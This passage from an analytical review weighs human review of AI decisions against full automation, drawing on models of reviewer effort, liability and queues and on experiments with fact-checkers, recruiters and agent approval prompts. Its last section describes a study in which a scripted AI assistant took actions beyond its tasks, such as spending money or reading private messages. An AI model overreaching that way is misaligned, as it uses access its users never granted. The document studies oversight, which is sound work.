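
| Overlap | Human alone is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
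| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is low, even a weak AI helps, because most of its evidence is new to the officer. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the officer's decisions worse, a better one improves them, and a very good one should decide alone. When overlap is high, the officer with AI never does better than both the officer alone and the AI alone. At 85% overlap, the AI alone already beats the officer with AI at a precision of 0.90, but an officer who ignored the AI would beat both until the AI's precision reached 1. Comparing only autonomy with validation would therefore favor autonomy in a range where the bank should not use the AI at all.

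In this model, full automation would never be optimal if people combined the signals perfectly, because they could always adopt the AI's answer and so could not do worse than the AI. With correlation neglect, full automation eventually becomes the better choice as the AI improves, an outcome Amin and colleagues call inevitable.

Their own assumptions don't support that conclusion for every business. If overlap is zero, nothing is double counted and the officer always helps. The AI's precision is also limited by the evidence it can reach. At 45% overlap, it needs a precision of 1.55 to do better without the officer. If the bank's files can only support a precision of 1.2, the AI will never reach 1.55, and the officer who has spoken to the bakery's owner remains useful.

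The result for perfect reviewers also has a gap, because the model leaves out the cost of their time. If a perfect reviewer improves decisions by €40 per file but costs €50 per file, that is a reason to automate.

It also matters whether people treat shared evidence as independent. According to the abstract of a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists ignored the correlation between their own information and the AI's, and also gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information. The people in Amin and colleagues' model, by contrast, know exactly how precise the AI is. The radiologists' two mistakes can partly cancel. In the small case, when both saw the same signal, an officer who gives the AI half the weight it deserves has an error of 0.52, compared with 5/9 (0.56) for an officer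 who trusts it fully. When the signals are independent, the same underweighting raises the error from 0.33 to 0.36.

The model gives some support to the claim about uncertainty. If the overlap is 85% and both signals have a precision of 1, raising the prior variance from 1 to 4 takes the hybrid from slightly worse than the AI (an error of 0.52 against 0.50) to slightly better (0.78 against 0.80). Double counting makes the officer trust the file too much relative to past experience, which does less damage when past experience is a poor guide. But the prior variance only measures uncertainty about the case. The model does not cover what happens when the bank no longer knows how often its AI is wrong, and the officer therefore no longer knows how much weight to give it.

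In this model, higher stakes multiply every error by the same amount, so they change the ranking only if the officer's time also has a cost. Squared error is an awkward measure for loans. The bank either approves or refuses an application, so a worse estimate does harm only if it changes that decision.

### Which AI to compare

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap is roughly a property of the business. If each new AI draws at random on the same pool of evidence, it picks up familiar and unfamiliar pieces in the same proportions. They accept that new kinds of data, or a change in what people attend to, would alter the overlap. Developers also need not draw evidence at random, and Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss.

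Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study a related design problem. In their model, a person hands whole categories of cases to an AI without reviewing its choices, and keeps the rest. In their example, if users never trust a flight-booking AI with business trips, its designer should stop training it on them and make it better at holidays, even if its average accuracy over all trips falls. They prove that such a team can do better with the AI that suits it best than with the AI that performs best alone, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

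How to measure the advantage of autonomy, $D$, depends on the purpose. To isolate the effect of review, a bank can test the same AI with and without officers. But the AI may do better alone in that test because it was built to work alone. To choose between the two arrangements, the bank should compare them using the best AI it could have for each.

### More time on the same file

In Amin and colleagues' model, the officer's signal has fixed precision, and nobody decides how long to spend improving it. Adding that decision shows that more review can make matters worse.

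The prior and the AI still each have a precision of 1, but the officer starts with a precision of 0.5, all of it from an interview that the AI did not use. The expected error is 0.40. The bank then orders an extra hour of review per file, which gives the officer a second reading with a precision of 0.5. If the officer spends the hour phoning the bakery's suppliers, the error falls to 0.33. If they spend it going through accounts that the AI has already used, and then treat their conclusion as independent, the error rises to 0.44. An officer who remembered where the figures came from could disregard the second reading and keep the error at 0.40.

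The value of an extra hour of review therefore varies, and the bank could not learn from the minutes recorded per file what kind of review the time was spent on. Review guidelines that direct officers back to the documents the AI scored may even be the wrong ones, at least where officers don't know what the AI has read.

### Why a reviewer stops looking

Officers also decide how much thought to give each case. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation, such as a bank, that must give the final decision either to an AI or to a human agent, such as an officer. In each case, one option is best for the bank and another is best for the officer. The other options would hurt both, and doing nothing gives each a payoff of zero. Initially, nobody knows which option is which. The AI finds out with probability $E$,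 and the officer finds out with a probability equal to their effort, $x$. Effort lowers the officer's payoff.

The bank gains $B$ from its own favourite option and $\alpha B$ from the officer's. The officer gains $b$ from their own favourite and $\beta b$ from the bank's. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean closer agreement. An AI with authority chooses the bank's favourite if it has found it, and otherwise takes the officer's suggestion. An officer with authority chooses their own favourite if they have found it, and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation.

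Neither is full autonomy, because the officer contributes under both. AI authority is closer to selective automation and human authority to validation.

If the AI decides, effort benefits the officer only when the AI draws a blank. If the officer decides, effort also lets them replace the bank's favourite with their own. When $b = 1$ and effort costs $x^2/2$, the officer's best choice is

$$x_{\text{AI}} = 1 - E, \qquad x_{\text{human}} = 1 - \beta E.$$

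The next table uses $B = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

| AI's chance of knowing ($E$) | Effort if AI decides | Effort if officer decides | Bank's gain if AI decides | Bank's gain if officer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.908 | 0.845 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.990 | 0.894 |

The bank should let the officer decide when the AI is mediocre, because the officer's extra effort is worth more than the bank loses on choices that suit the officer. It should give the authority to a good AI instead, and once $E$ reaches $\alpha$, AI authority is better however hard the officer would work.

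When the AI is nearly always right, an officer's effort falls to almost nothing without the final say. In the table, about half the effort remains if the officer has the final say, but only because they want something different from the bank. They are looking for ways to replace a good decision with one they prefer, which the bank would consider a false override. An officer who wanted exactly what the bank wants ($\beta = 1$) would work no harder with the final say than without it.

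A better AI can leave the bank worse off. With the AI in charge and $\alpha = 0.8$, the bank's gain is 0.80 without any AI, drops to 0.69 when the AI knows the answer 37.5% of the time, and recovers to 0.80 only at 75%. Athey and colleagues therefore describe cases in which the organisation would choose an "unreliable AI", which performs below what is technically possible, so that people keep doing the work. They also describe an "antagonistic AI", whose recommendations people dislike so much that they do the work to avoid them.

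These results rest on an assumption that suits trucks and hiring better than error checking. In the basic model, the AI either finds the correct answer or makes no recommendation, so its recommendations are never wrong for the bank and the officer has no errors to catch. The model also assumes that the officer knows $E$ exactly and has no professional pride or fear of blame.

Oversight intensity does not appear in this model either. The model treats authority as an all-or-nothing choice, and effort as the officer's response to that choice and to the AI's quality. A bank can set the share of files that officers open and the power they have over them. It can also require officers to spend twenty minutes on each file, but the model suggests that how they use that time depends on what they stand to gain.

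### Paying people to find rare errors

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) model an AI that is wrong with probability $e$ and a person who catches an error with probability $q(x)$, which depends on the person's effort $x$. The share of wrong final decisions is then $e\,(1 - q(x))$.

In the simplest version, an officer who exerts effort $x$ catches an AI error with probability $q(x) = x$, effort costs $x^2/2$, and the officer earns $R$ for each correct decision. The officer's best effort is $eR$, where $e$ is the AI's error rate, up to a maximum of 1. If $R = 10$ and the AI is wrong 8% of the time, the officer catches 80% of the errors and 1.6% of final decisions are wrong. If a better AI is wrong 5% of the time, the officer catches half of the errors and 2.5% of final decisions are wrong. The better AI therefore improves decisions under full autonomy but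 worsens them when the officer reviews its work.

System-level supervision can have the same effect. A rule that blocks the AI's most obvious mistakes leaves fewer errors for officers to find, so they have less reason to look. In this example, tighter limits that cut the AI's error rate from 8% to 5% would move $D$ towards autonomy.

As the AI improves, the gain from checking also shrinks faster than the break-even formula implies. If reviewers catch a constant share of errors, cutting the AI's errors to a tenth cuts the savings from review to a tenth. If reviewers' effort, and with it their catch rate, also falls to a tenth, the savings fall to a hundredth.

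The bank could raise the reward. To keep the officer catching half the errors, $R$ must be 10 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time and 100 when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that every payment rule based only on accuracy has this problem. Cleverer rules may make the payment rise more slowly, but it still grows without limit as errors become rare. Random spot checks don't help, since the AI got nearly all the checked files right.

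Their remedy is for the bank to plant errors in a small share of the AI's proposals, where it knows the right answers, and pay the officer a bonus for each one corrected. With 5% planted files and a bonus of 10, the officer's effort in the simple case is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$, however good the AI is, and the expected bonus is 0.25 per file. Like Athey and colleagues' unreliable AI, this gives the officer a reason to make an effort, but at far less risk, because the AI is unreliable only where the bank already knows the answer.

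Planting errors works only if officers cannot tell them from real ones. Yin and colleagues warn that artificial errors need to resemble natural ones, and suggest reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. A bank that did so would be training its officers to find last year's errors, which may be little help when energy prices have changed. The bank would also need to make sure it withdrew every planted file before an offer went out.

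Yin and colleagues' result extends earlier work by Bastani and Cachon, who showed that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that firms might rationally respond by limiting their use of AI, letting it decide and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua also presents a formal model in which effort may fall as accuracy rises, and tests the prediction on people.

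*Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. An officer who is trying hard may still overlook the one bad file in 200, so financial incentives may not be the whole problem.

### Whose loss the reviewer feels

The best theoretical argument for validation in risky decisions may be that higher stakes should make people look harder. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts the AI's advice unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the effort of thinking divided by the sum of the reward for a right decision and the penalty for a wrong one. If effort is set at 1 and the reward and penalty add up to 20, an officer who would be right 93% of the time still defers to an AI that is right 90% of the time, because the three-point gap is below the five-point threshold. If the reward and penalty were ten times larger,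 thinking would be worthwhile for any gap above half a point.

In the simple version of Yin and colleagues' model, if the officer's reward rises in proportion to the bank's loss, doubling both quadruples what review saves. Each caught error is worth twice as much, and the officer catches twice as many, until they catch them all. But the argument depends on the stakes being high for the officer too. If the officer gets the same salary and small bonus whether the loan is €20,000 or €2 million, the catch rate doesn't change.

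In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker can do a task by hand, pass it to the AI and check the result, or pass it to the AI without checking, and the worker's best choice can differ from the institution's. With the default figures, a worker of middling efficiency gets a payoff of 2.0 for doing the task by hand and 3.1 for using the AI without checking, while the institution's payoff falls from 6.75 to 4.9. The worker starts checking only if their ability to find errors exceeds about 0.18 on the model's scale, but the institution would want them to check if it exceeds about 0.02.

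A small increase in the effort of working by hand can also change behaviour suddenly. With the same figures, a worker who is poor at finding errors does everything by hand if the effort is 1.3, but hands everything over unchecked if it is 1.5. The model doesn't assume that anyone is lazy or biased. A bank that requires validation removes the choice of working by hand, but its officers can still sign without reading.

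The model assumes that workers know how good they are at finding errors. *Counting the Bandages* gives some support for the model's focus on effort, though only from AI reviewers. They corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which they looked up a line that exposed it. But nine lookups covered the whole brief, whereas a loan file has no such limit, so an officer can work hard and still never learn about the roadworks.

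A bank might respond by adding a second reviewer. Suppose one officer working alone would catch half of the AI's errors, given the AI's error rate and the reward for a correct final decision. If two officers review the decision and both earn the reward when it is right, each has less reason to look, because the other may catch the error. In the simple version of Yin and colleagues' model, each then catches a third of the errors, and together they catch 56%. If each still caught half, together they would catch 75%.

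### Liability

The law also decides who bears the loss. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a manufacturer that chooses how accurate to make an AI and a user who chooses how much effort to put into judgment. In the model, if the user understands the AI's accuracy, it is best to make the user fully liable for harm to others, because the user then exerts the right effort and will pay the manufacturer for the right accuracy.

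If the user overrates the AI, they exert too little effort, and the manufacturer can profit from the mistake by choosing the wrong level of accuracy. Shifting part of the liability to the manufacturer can then improve accuracy and, under some conditions, the user's effort. But in an earlier version, *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (2022), Obidzinski and Oytana find that making the manufacturer strictly liable can stop the user exercising judgment at all, and they favour a negligence rule where courts can apply one. That rule is unavailable in the later model because nobody can observe how hard the user thought.

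Following Agrawal and colleagues, these models assume that the user puts effort into working out what each outcome would be worth, rather than directly checking the AI's prediction. They also treat the user as a single person, whereas a bank's liability affects its loan officers only through their contracts, bonuses and fear of dismissal.

*Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models the decision whether to review a case at all. An algorithm's provider sees a detailed score but sends the decision maker only advice, and the decision maker must incur a fixed cost to look further. Because the two share the losses, the provider chooses its advice to trigger or prevent reviews, and may give the same advice for cases that should be treated differently. The human and algorithm together can then do worse than the better of the two alone, even when the provider and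 decision maker both reason perfectly. This limits Amin and colleagues' result that automation is never optimal when reviewers are perfect, because reviewers can only combine the information they receive. Yang finds that shifting liability towards the decision maker reduces the distortion from the provider's strategic advice.

### When reviewers run out of time

An officer with the right information and a good reason to use it may still have too many files. *Flow-by-Flow* gives an example in which AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

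*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, treats cases referred to people as a queue. If one bank officer handles an average of three cases an hour and cases arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 80 minutes when 2.4 cases arrive each hour, three hours when 2.7 arrive, and more than six hours when 2.85 arrive. At three an hour, the queue grows without limit. If the bank sends offers immediately and can withdraw them only within four hours, the average case is reviewed in time at 2.7 cases an hour, but most are reviewed too late at 2.85. The bank therefore has to decide how many cases to refer and how many officers to employ together.

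*Queue & AI* models busy teams as letting more drafts through unread, but reviewers are more willing to check when a missed error would cause larger losses and when checking is more effective. High stakes therefore partly offset the effect of congestion, provided that reviewers take the organisation's losses into account.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study a system whose AI goes through periods of lower reliability and whose decisions a limited number of people can overrule. They prove that the best policy refers fewer cases to people as the backlog grows and more when the AI's reliability falls. These two aims can conflict. If a sudden rise in energy prices made a bank's AI less reliable, the bank would want to refer more cases, but the extra referrals would add to the backlog and give it a reason to refer fewer. Beyond a certain combination of workload and drift,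 no referral policy can keep the system safe without the backlog growing indefinitely.

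## Laboratory and online experiments on people checking AI

Experiments can show how closely real people resemble the reviewers in these models. To estimate the advantage of autonomy, $D$, an experiment has to measure both how well the AI decides alone and how well people decide with its help. Many experiments only compare people who have AI with people who don't. That comparison is useful to a firm that must keep people in charge, but a bank can't use it to find out whether its officers improve on the AI's decisions.

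### Who is better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments dated from January 2020 to June 2023 and scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a $g$ of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

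On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g$ = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger, at −0.27, on decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options. On tasks where participants created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was +0.19, though this could be due to chance. Approving loans and setting prices are decision tasks. Changing live software involves both creating the change and deciding whether to approve it.

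These averages combine two groups with opposite results. Where the AI alone outperformed people alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54, so $D$ was positive. $D$ was negative where people outperformed the AI, because the combination beat people by 0.46 and therefore beat the AI by more than that. A bank seriously considering full autonomy probably has an AI at least as good as its officers, so the first figure is more relevant.

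Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the reversal with another team's experiments, which varied the task but kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI got 27 out of 100 birds wrong. People working with the AI got 17 more right than the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its errors, a catch rate of at least 63%. For every 100 hotel reviews, people wrongly overrode the AI four more times than they corrected it.

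There was room for improvement on the hotel reviews too. If people's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, someone who always knew which to believe would have been right about 88% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This would explain both rows, but the comparison can't prove it because birds and hotel reviews differ in many other ways.

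The meta-analysis cannot test the claim about oversight because Vaccaro and colleagues did not code how many cases people checked, how long they had for each, or how serious a mistake would be. They coded eleven other features of each experiment, including the type of task, the type of participant and whether the AI gave explanations. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly describe one kind of human–AI decision. The experiments also differ so much that the average result is a poor forecast for any particular bank.

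### Newer AI, similar results

All of this AI predates mid-2023, so the losses might have shrunk since. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

The next update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, did not continue that trend. It covered experiments with generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier meta-analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone ($g$ = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

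The first figure comes from 1,955 results in 420 papers, but only 171 of those results, from 54 experiments, include the AI's performance on its own. Removing eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. The experiments that measured this may also differ from those that didn't.

AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues did the human checks themselves, covering only 30 papers at each stage. The update included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the AI in it is probably well behind the newest models.

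In the updated meta-analysis, human–AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier meta-analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to show whether this helped. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new result as an idea for future experiments to test, because studies that divide the work may also differ from the others in several other ways.

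### Average accuracy and expensive errors

Both meta-analyses measure average performance, which may be the wrong measure for high-risk decisions. A reviewer of an early draft of the 2024 article raised this objection, which appears in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The reviewer argued that firms insist on human involvement in high-stakes settings because they worry about rare failures, and that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system. In the published version, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

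Suppose a bank's AI gets 50 of 1,000 loan applications wrong. Officers who check its decisions stop 10 bad loans that would have cost the bank €90,000 each, but wrongly refuse 20 good ones that would have earned €6,000 each. Errors rise from 50 to 60, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94%, which would count as worse performance in a meta-analysis. The bank is still €780,000 better off, before paying the officers.

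This makes the pooled loss weaker evidence against human validation than it first appears. It is not evidence for validation either, since the averages do not show that people catch expensive errors more often than cheap ones.

### Automating only the confident cases

If people do harm mainly by overruling a more accurate AI, a firm could send them only the cases they are likely to judge better than the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this idea on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026).

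Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers then calibrated these estimates against the known answers, so that about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the more likely answer, and its accuracy on statements rated $x$ is the larger of $x$ and $1-x$.

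In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each in July 2024. They saw the AI's estimate and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate probability estimates improved their chances of winning another $20. Agarwal and colleagues used these judgments to estimate $V(x)$, the probability that a person who sees the estimate $x$ classifies the statement correctly.

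| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy of a person who sees the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI on statements where its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The best rule is therefore to give people the statements within the range and let the AI decide the others.

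$V$ also lets the researchers predict the accuracy of a policy before they try it. They assign the AI's accuracy to each statement the AI decides, and $V(x)$ to each statement passed to a person who sees the estimate. People who don't see the estimate know only the share of true statements among those passed to them, which was 57%, so their predicted accuracy is $V(57\%)$, or 64%. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they receive, and not on the AI's wording or the difficulty of the statements.

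Whether to show people the AI's estimate depends on the shape of $V$. Suppose the AI rates one statement at 40% and another at 60%. People's average accuracy is the average of $V(40\%)$ and $V(60\%)$ if they see these figures, and $V(50\%)$ if they see 50% for both. Showing the exact figures helps because $V$ bends upwards away from the middle, but it can't help much in the range where people should decide, because $V$ is nearly flat there.

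In the second stage, in September 2024, about 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case and see one of three AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
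| People decide every case and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, which the researchers could work out from its existing answers without recruiting participants. The best policy beat it by 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's estimate on the cases passed to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The estimate was much more useful when people had to decide every case, because it helped them on the cases that the AI should have decided.

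The predictions were furthest off for people without AI, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements the AI is confident about also tend to be easier for people.

The sign of $D$ therefore depends on which hybrid is used. Full autonomy was 73.3% accurate, 1.0 point better than a hybrid in which people decided every case (72.3%) and 1.6 points worse than selective automation, in which people decided a little under half of the cases (74.9%). Accuracy thus rose and then fell as people decided more cases. Reviewer fatigue or time pressure isn't needed to explain the fall, because the extra cases were ones on which people did worse than the AI. Which cases people decided mattered as much as how many. Giving them a random half would have produced an accuracy of about 72.8%, halfway between full autonomy and full review.

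Selective automation also saved time. When people saw the estimate on every case, they averaged 45 seconds per statement. Counting automated statements as zero seconds, the average fell to 20 seconds under the best policy, and to 16 seconds if people did not see the estimate.

### Too much trust and too little

People who check AI can over-rely on it, accepting wrong proposals and lowering the catch rate, or under-rely on it, rejecting right proposals and producing false overrides. In the fact-checking experiment, under-reliance hurt performance more than over-reliance did. On statements where the AI was confident, participants would have done better by copying its answer.

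Agarwal and colleagues trace this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Double counting evidence that people shared with the AI probably mattered little, because their own assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's.

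By contrast, the radiologists in the earlier study erred mainly by giving the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves. Both mistakes make people overrule the AI too often. To fix this, a bank would need to know which mistake its officers make, because telling them how good the AI is won't correct overconfidence in their own reading of the accounts.

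The experiment also supports the models in which people try less hard when the AI seems sure. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. But seeing the AI's estimate hardly changed the overall quality of the evidence people gathered. On statements that the AI confidently rated false, it made their own evidence only 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer.

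### What a better AI changes

Agarwal and colleagues used the same $V$ to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The model classified 86.4% of statements correctly by itself. If people decided every case after seeing its estimate, accuracy would fall to a predicted 83.0%. Under the best policy, people would decide 13.9% of cases, but the gain in accuracy over full autonomy would be less than half a percentage point. Most of those cases would lie near the edge of the range, where people do barely better than the AI.

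The predicted loss from full review is 3.4 points with the newer model, which makes the case for validating everything look much weaker than it did with GPT-4o. But nobody in the experiment worked with the newer model, so the prediction assumes that people would respond to its estimates as participants in 2024 responded to GPT-4o's. The answer key is also a less reliable measure when the AI is this accurate. The researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous answers in the key.

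A gain of half a point could still be worthwhile if errors were expensive. In this experiment, every error counted the same and cost the participant only a small bonus, so it doesn't show how people behave when one mistake can cost €90,000. However, Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can replace accuracy in $V$ with another measure of success, so a bank could use the money gained or lost to work out whether such a gain is worthwhile.

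### Uncertain cases and uncertain error rates

The experiment supports human decisions on uncertain cases only when it was uncertain whether a statement was true but the researchers knew exactly how often the AI was right at each level of confidence. This kind of uncertainty is closer to what Sebastian and colleagues call ambiguity than to uncertainty about the error rate.

Suppose conditions changed, and only 57% of the statements the AI rated 81% likely to be true were in fact true. The rule would still automate them, with 57% accuracy. People who knew the correct figure would get 64% right, but under the rule they wouldn't see these statements. If they did see them, along with the outdated 81% estimate, it could mislead them. Selective automation is therefore most likely to fail in the conditions where a cautious bank would most want human judgment.

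There is little reason to assume that people would make up for this. *Confirmation bias* describes a study by Liu and colleagues (2021) that gave people and AI three difficult tasks with examples unlike those the AI had trained on. The human–AI teams did not beat the AI alone. Lai and colleagues' keyword rules did improve on a model facing unfamiliar examples, but people wrote those rules in advance instead of reviewing the model's answers one at a time. The results may differ because the tasks did, or because people are better at identifying a kind of case the AI handles badly than at spotting its individual errors.

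### Recruiters with a good AI and a better one

Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes reviewers less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test. He asked recruiters to judge only mathematical ability, so he could check their choices against the test results.

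In one experiment, recruiters were randomly given a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and were told which they had. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on the applications, followed its advice less automatically and judged candidates more accurately than those with the better AI. These effects came mainly from more experienced recruiters. Their willingness to disagree with the AI helped when it was weak but did harm when it was perfect, because every change they made overrode a correct recommendation.

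The prediction comes from a simple model of effort. A recruiter who looks closely always finds the right answer, but looking closely takes effort. If avoiding that effort is worth a tenth as much as a right decision, the recruiter follows the AI whenever its signal leaves less than a 10% chance of being wrong. A useless AI's signal never brings the chance of error that low, so the recruiter always looks closely and makes no mistakes. Following a perfect AI also leads to no mistakes. Between these extremes, a more precise AI more often leads the recruiter to stop looking closely while it can still be wrong.

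Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better decisions from a weaker AI, but this doesn't hold for a firm that can let the AI decide. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) compared the recruiters with the AI alone, using accuracy figures he calculated from Dell'Acqua's regression results.

| AI given to recruiters | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy of recruiters | $D$, in percentage points |
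|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | −0.4 |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | +10.6 |

If these figures are right, the difference between the two groups of recruiters was only one point. Replacing the weaker AI with the better one improved autonomous decisions by ten points but left reviewed decisions about the same. Collins therefore recommends removing recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. The applications held only survey data, so recruiters had little chance to learn anything an AI could not use. A loan officer who can phone the bakery's owner for more information might do better.

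Collins also doubts that the effect of AI quality would replicate. The descriptions that recruiters read differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, they said that the better AI had performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", and this wording may have changed how much effort recruiters made. The difference in decision quality was clearer on a measure that took recruiters' confidence into account, but even there it was only just statistically significant. The evidence that a better AI makes final decisions worse is therefore weak, but there is stronger evidence that recruiters wasted most of the better AI's advantage, because that finding rests on a gap of ten points instead of one.

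In this experiment, the recruiters' effort was a response to the AI, and Dell'Acqua did not vary how much checking they had to do. Other researchers have tried to make people think harder before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos state in the title of a 2021 paper that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance. These functions interrupt quick acceptance, for example by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

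Reducing over-reliance does not always improve decisions. On the fake hotel reviews, the AI was much more accurate than people, so making them trust it less would help only if they mostly did so when it was wrong. A study that forces people to judge independently therefore needs to report how often they override correct proposals and how accurate the AI is alone, as well as how many wrong proposals they accept.

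### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent that works through email, payment systems or code asks its supervisor to make many small decisions instead of one large one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, varied how many of these decisions people had to make. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of messages, travel and purchases. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the tasks.

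People in the first group approved or refused each action. In the second group, an AI model let eight of the required actions through and referred the other ten actions, including all seven that overreached, to the participants. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and then decided the cases that fell under "ask".

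| Who decides | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| AI filter refers some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

No group let the agent act unsupervised, but because the actions were scripted, all 18 that people were supposed to stop would have gone through. People who had to approve each action caught 59.6% of these, but also wrongly refused 5.9% of the required actions. With the filter, wrong refusals fell to 3.1%.

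By the break-even formula, if we ignore people's time, requiring human approval for every action was worthwhile in this experiment if an overreach did at least 0.16 times as much harm as blocking a required action. But 39% of this agent's actions overreached. If only 1% did, and people caught the same share of overreaches, an overreach would have to do 9.8 times as much harm as blocking a required action. With the filter, that threshold would be 5.7, provided the filter still referred every overreach.

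Nearly halving the number of prompts did not make people stricter. The second group blocked slightly fewer overreaching actions than the first, although the groups were small and the difference may be due to chance. This appears to count against the idea that repeated requests reduce scrutiny, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". But the first group spent less than two and a half minutes on its decisions in total, so someone who has approved an agent's actions all day may behave differently.

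Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the third group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer overreaching actions than the first. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Part of this difference may arise because prompts about private data went only to people who had not chosen "never" for it. That cannot explain the whole result, because the third group still blocked fewer overreaching actions when the count includes those stopped by "never" rules.

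The rules set in advance failed mainly because people rarely used them to forbid anything. Only 16 of the 140 rules were "never" rules, and those blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered. Rules set in advance are a form of system-level supervision, but the result does not by itself show that such supervision works badly, because an organisation can set the prohibitions itself. A bank, for example, can set a firm limit on loan size instead of leaving that choice to each officer.

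Yan randomly assigned participants at first, but later recruited extra people only for the third group. The definition of an error is also debatable, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, even if the participant was glad of it. Some people who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it.

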